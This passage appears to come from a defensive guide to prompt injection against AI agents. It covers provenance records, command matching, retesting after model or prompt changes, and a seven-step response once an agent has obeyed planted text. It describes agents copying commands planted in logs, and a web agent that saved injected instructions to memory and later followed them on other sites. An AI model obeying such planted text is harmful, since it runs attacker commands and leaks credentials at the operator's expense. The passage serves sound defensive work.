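|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last figure fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links that show which text came from which. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the test, and they have not tried the method on live production systems, so it may do worse there. The overhead is low, at about 524 bytes per record and less than a tenth of a millisecond for a typical check that needs no model. They suggest introducing the records for actions and approvals first, then source labels, summaries and memory, and finally rollbacks.

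Software can use the same records to compare each proposed command with the untrusted text the agent has read. It should look for whole commands and unusual values, such as web addresses, package names and permission roles, since ordinary service names would match constantly. It should also ignore spacing and line breaks, because some planted commands run over several lines. If it finds a match, it can stop the command and show an engineer the matching text. A match isn't proof of an attack, since Ruth may order a release that a log line also mentions. The check also misses commands that the agent words itself, so a command can pass and still be unsafe.

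A test result applies only to the system the team tested. Adding two sentences to LogJack's prompt stopped GPT-4o from copying planted commands, and the software around a model can also change how it behaves. So the team should repeat the staging test whenever it changes the model, prompt or tools, or connects a new source of text. A small change might need only one trial of each text, but a new model needs the full set of trials and another round of adaptive attacks.

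### After the agent obeys planted text

Undoing the harmful command isn't enough, because the attacker may have copied credentials or left instructions that the agent will read again. The response has seven steps:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials, along with any others it could have read.
2. Save the action records, memory and configuration before changing them.
3. Use the records to trace the planted text forward to every command, ticket, saved note and other agent it reached.
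4. Inspect the agent's memory for notes derived from that text, including summaries that no longer name their source. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attack in which a web agent saved instructions from one product page and later followed them on other sites.
5. Compare the agent's configuration with the last approved version. This includes its prompt, rule files, tool list, MCP servers, scheduled tasks and standing permissions. Cancel any unused approvals.
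6. Restore the system, the conversation history and the memory to the same point in time. If the company runs its own model server, clear the server's cache too.
7. Turn the attack into a staging case with a harmless marker, and run the whole test before restoring the agent's permissions.

It is easy to forget the model server's cache, which can save time by storing a processed form of a conversation and may keep it after other software deletes the text. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Companies that use a commercial model service usually can't inspect its cache, so they should start a new session and resend only the text they have checked.
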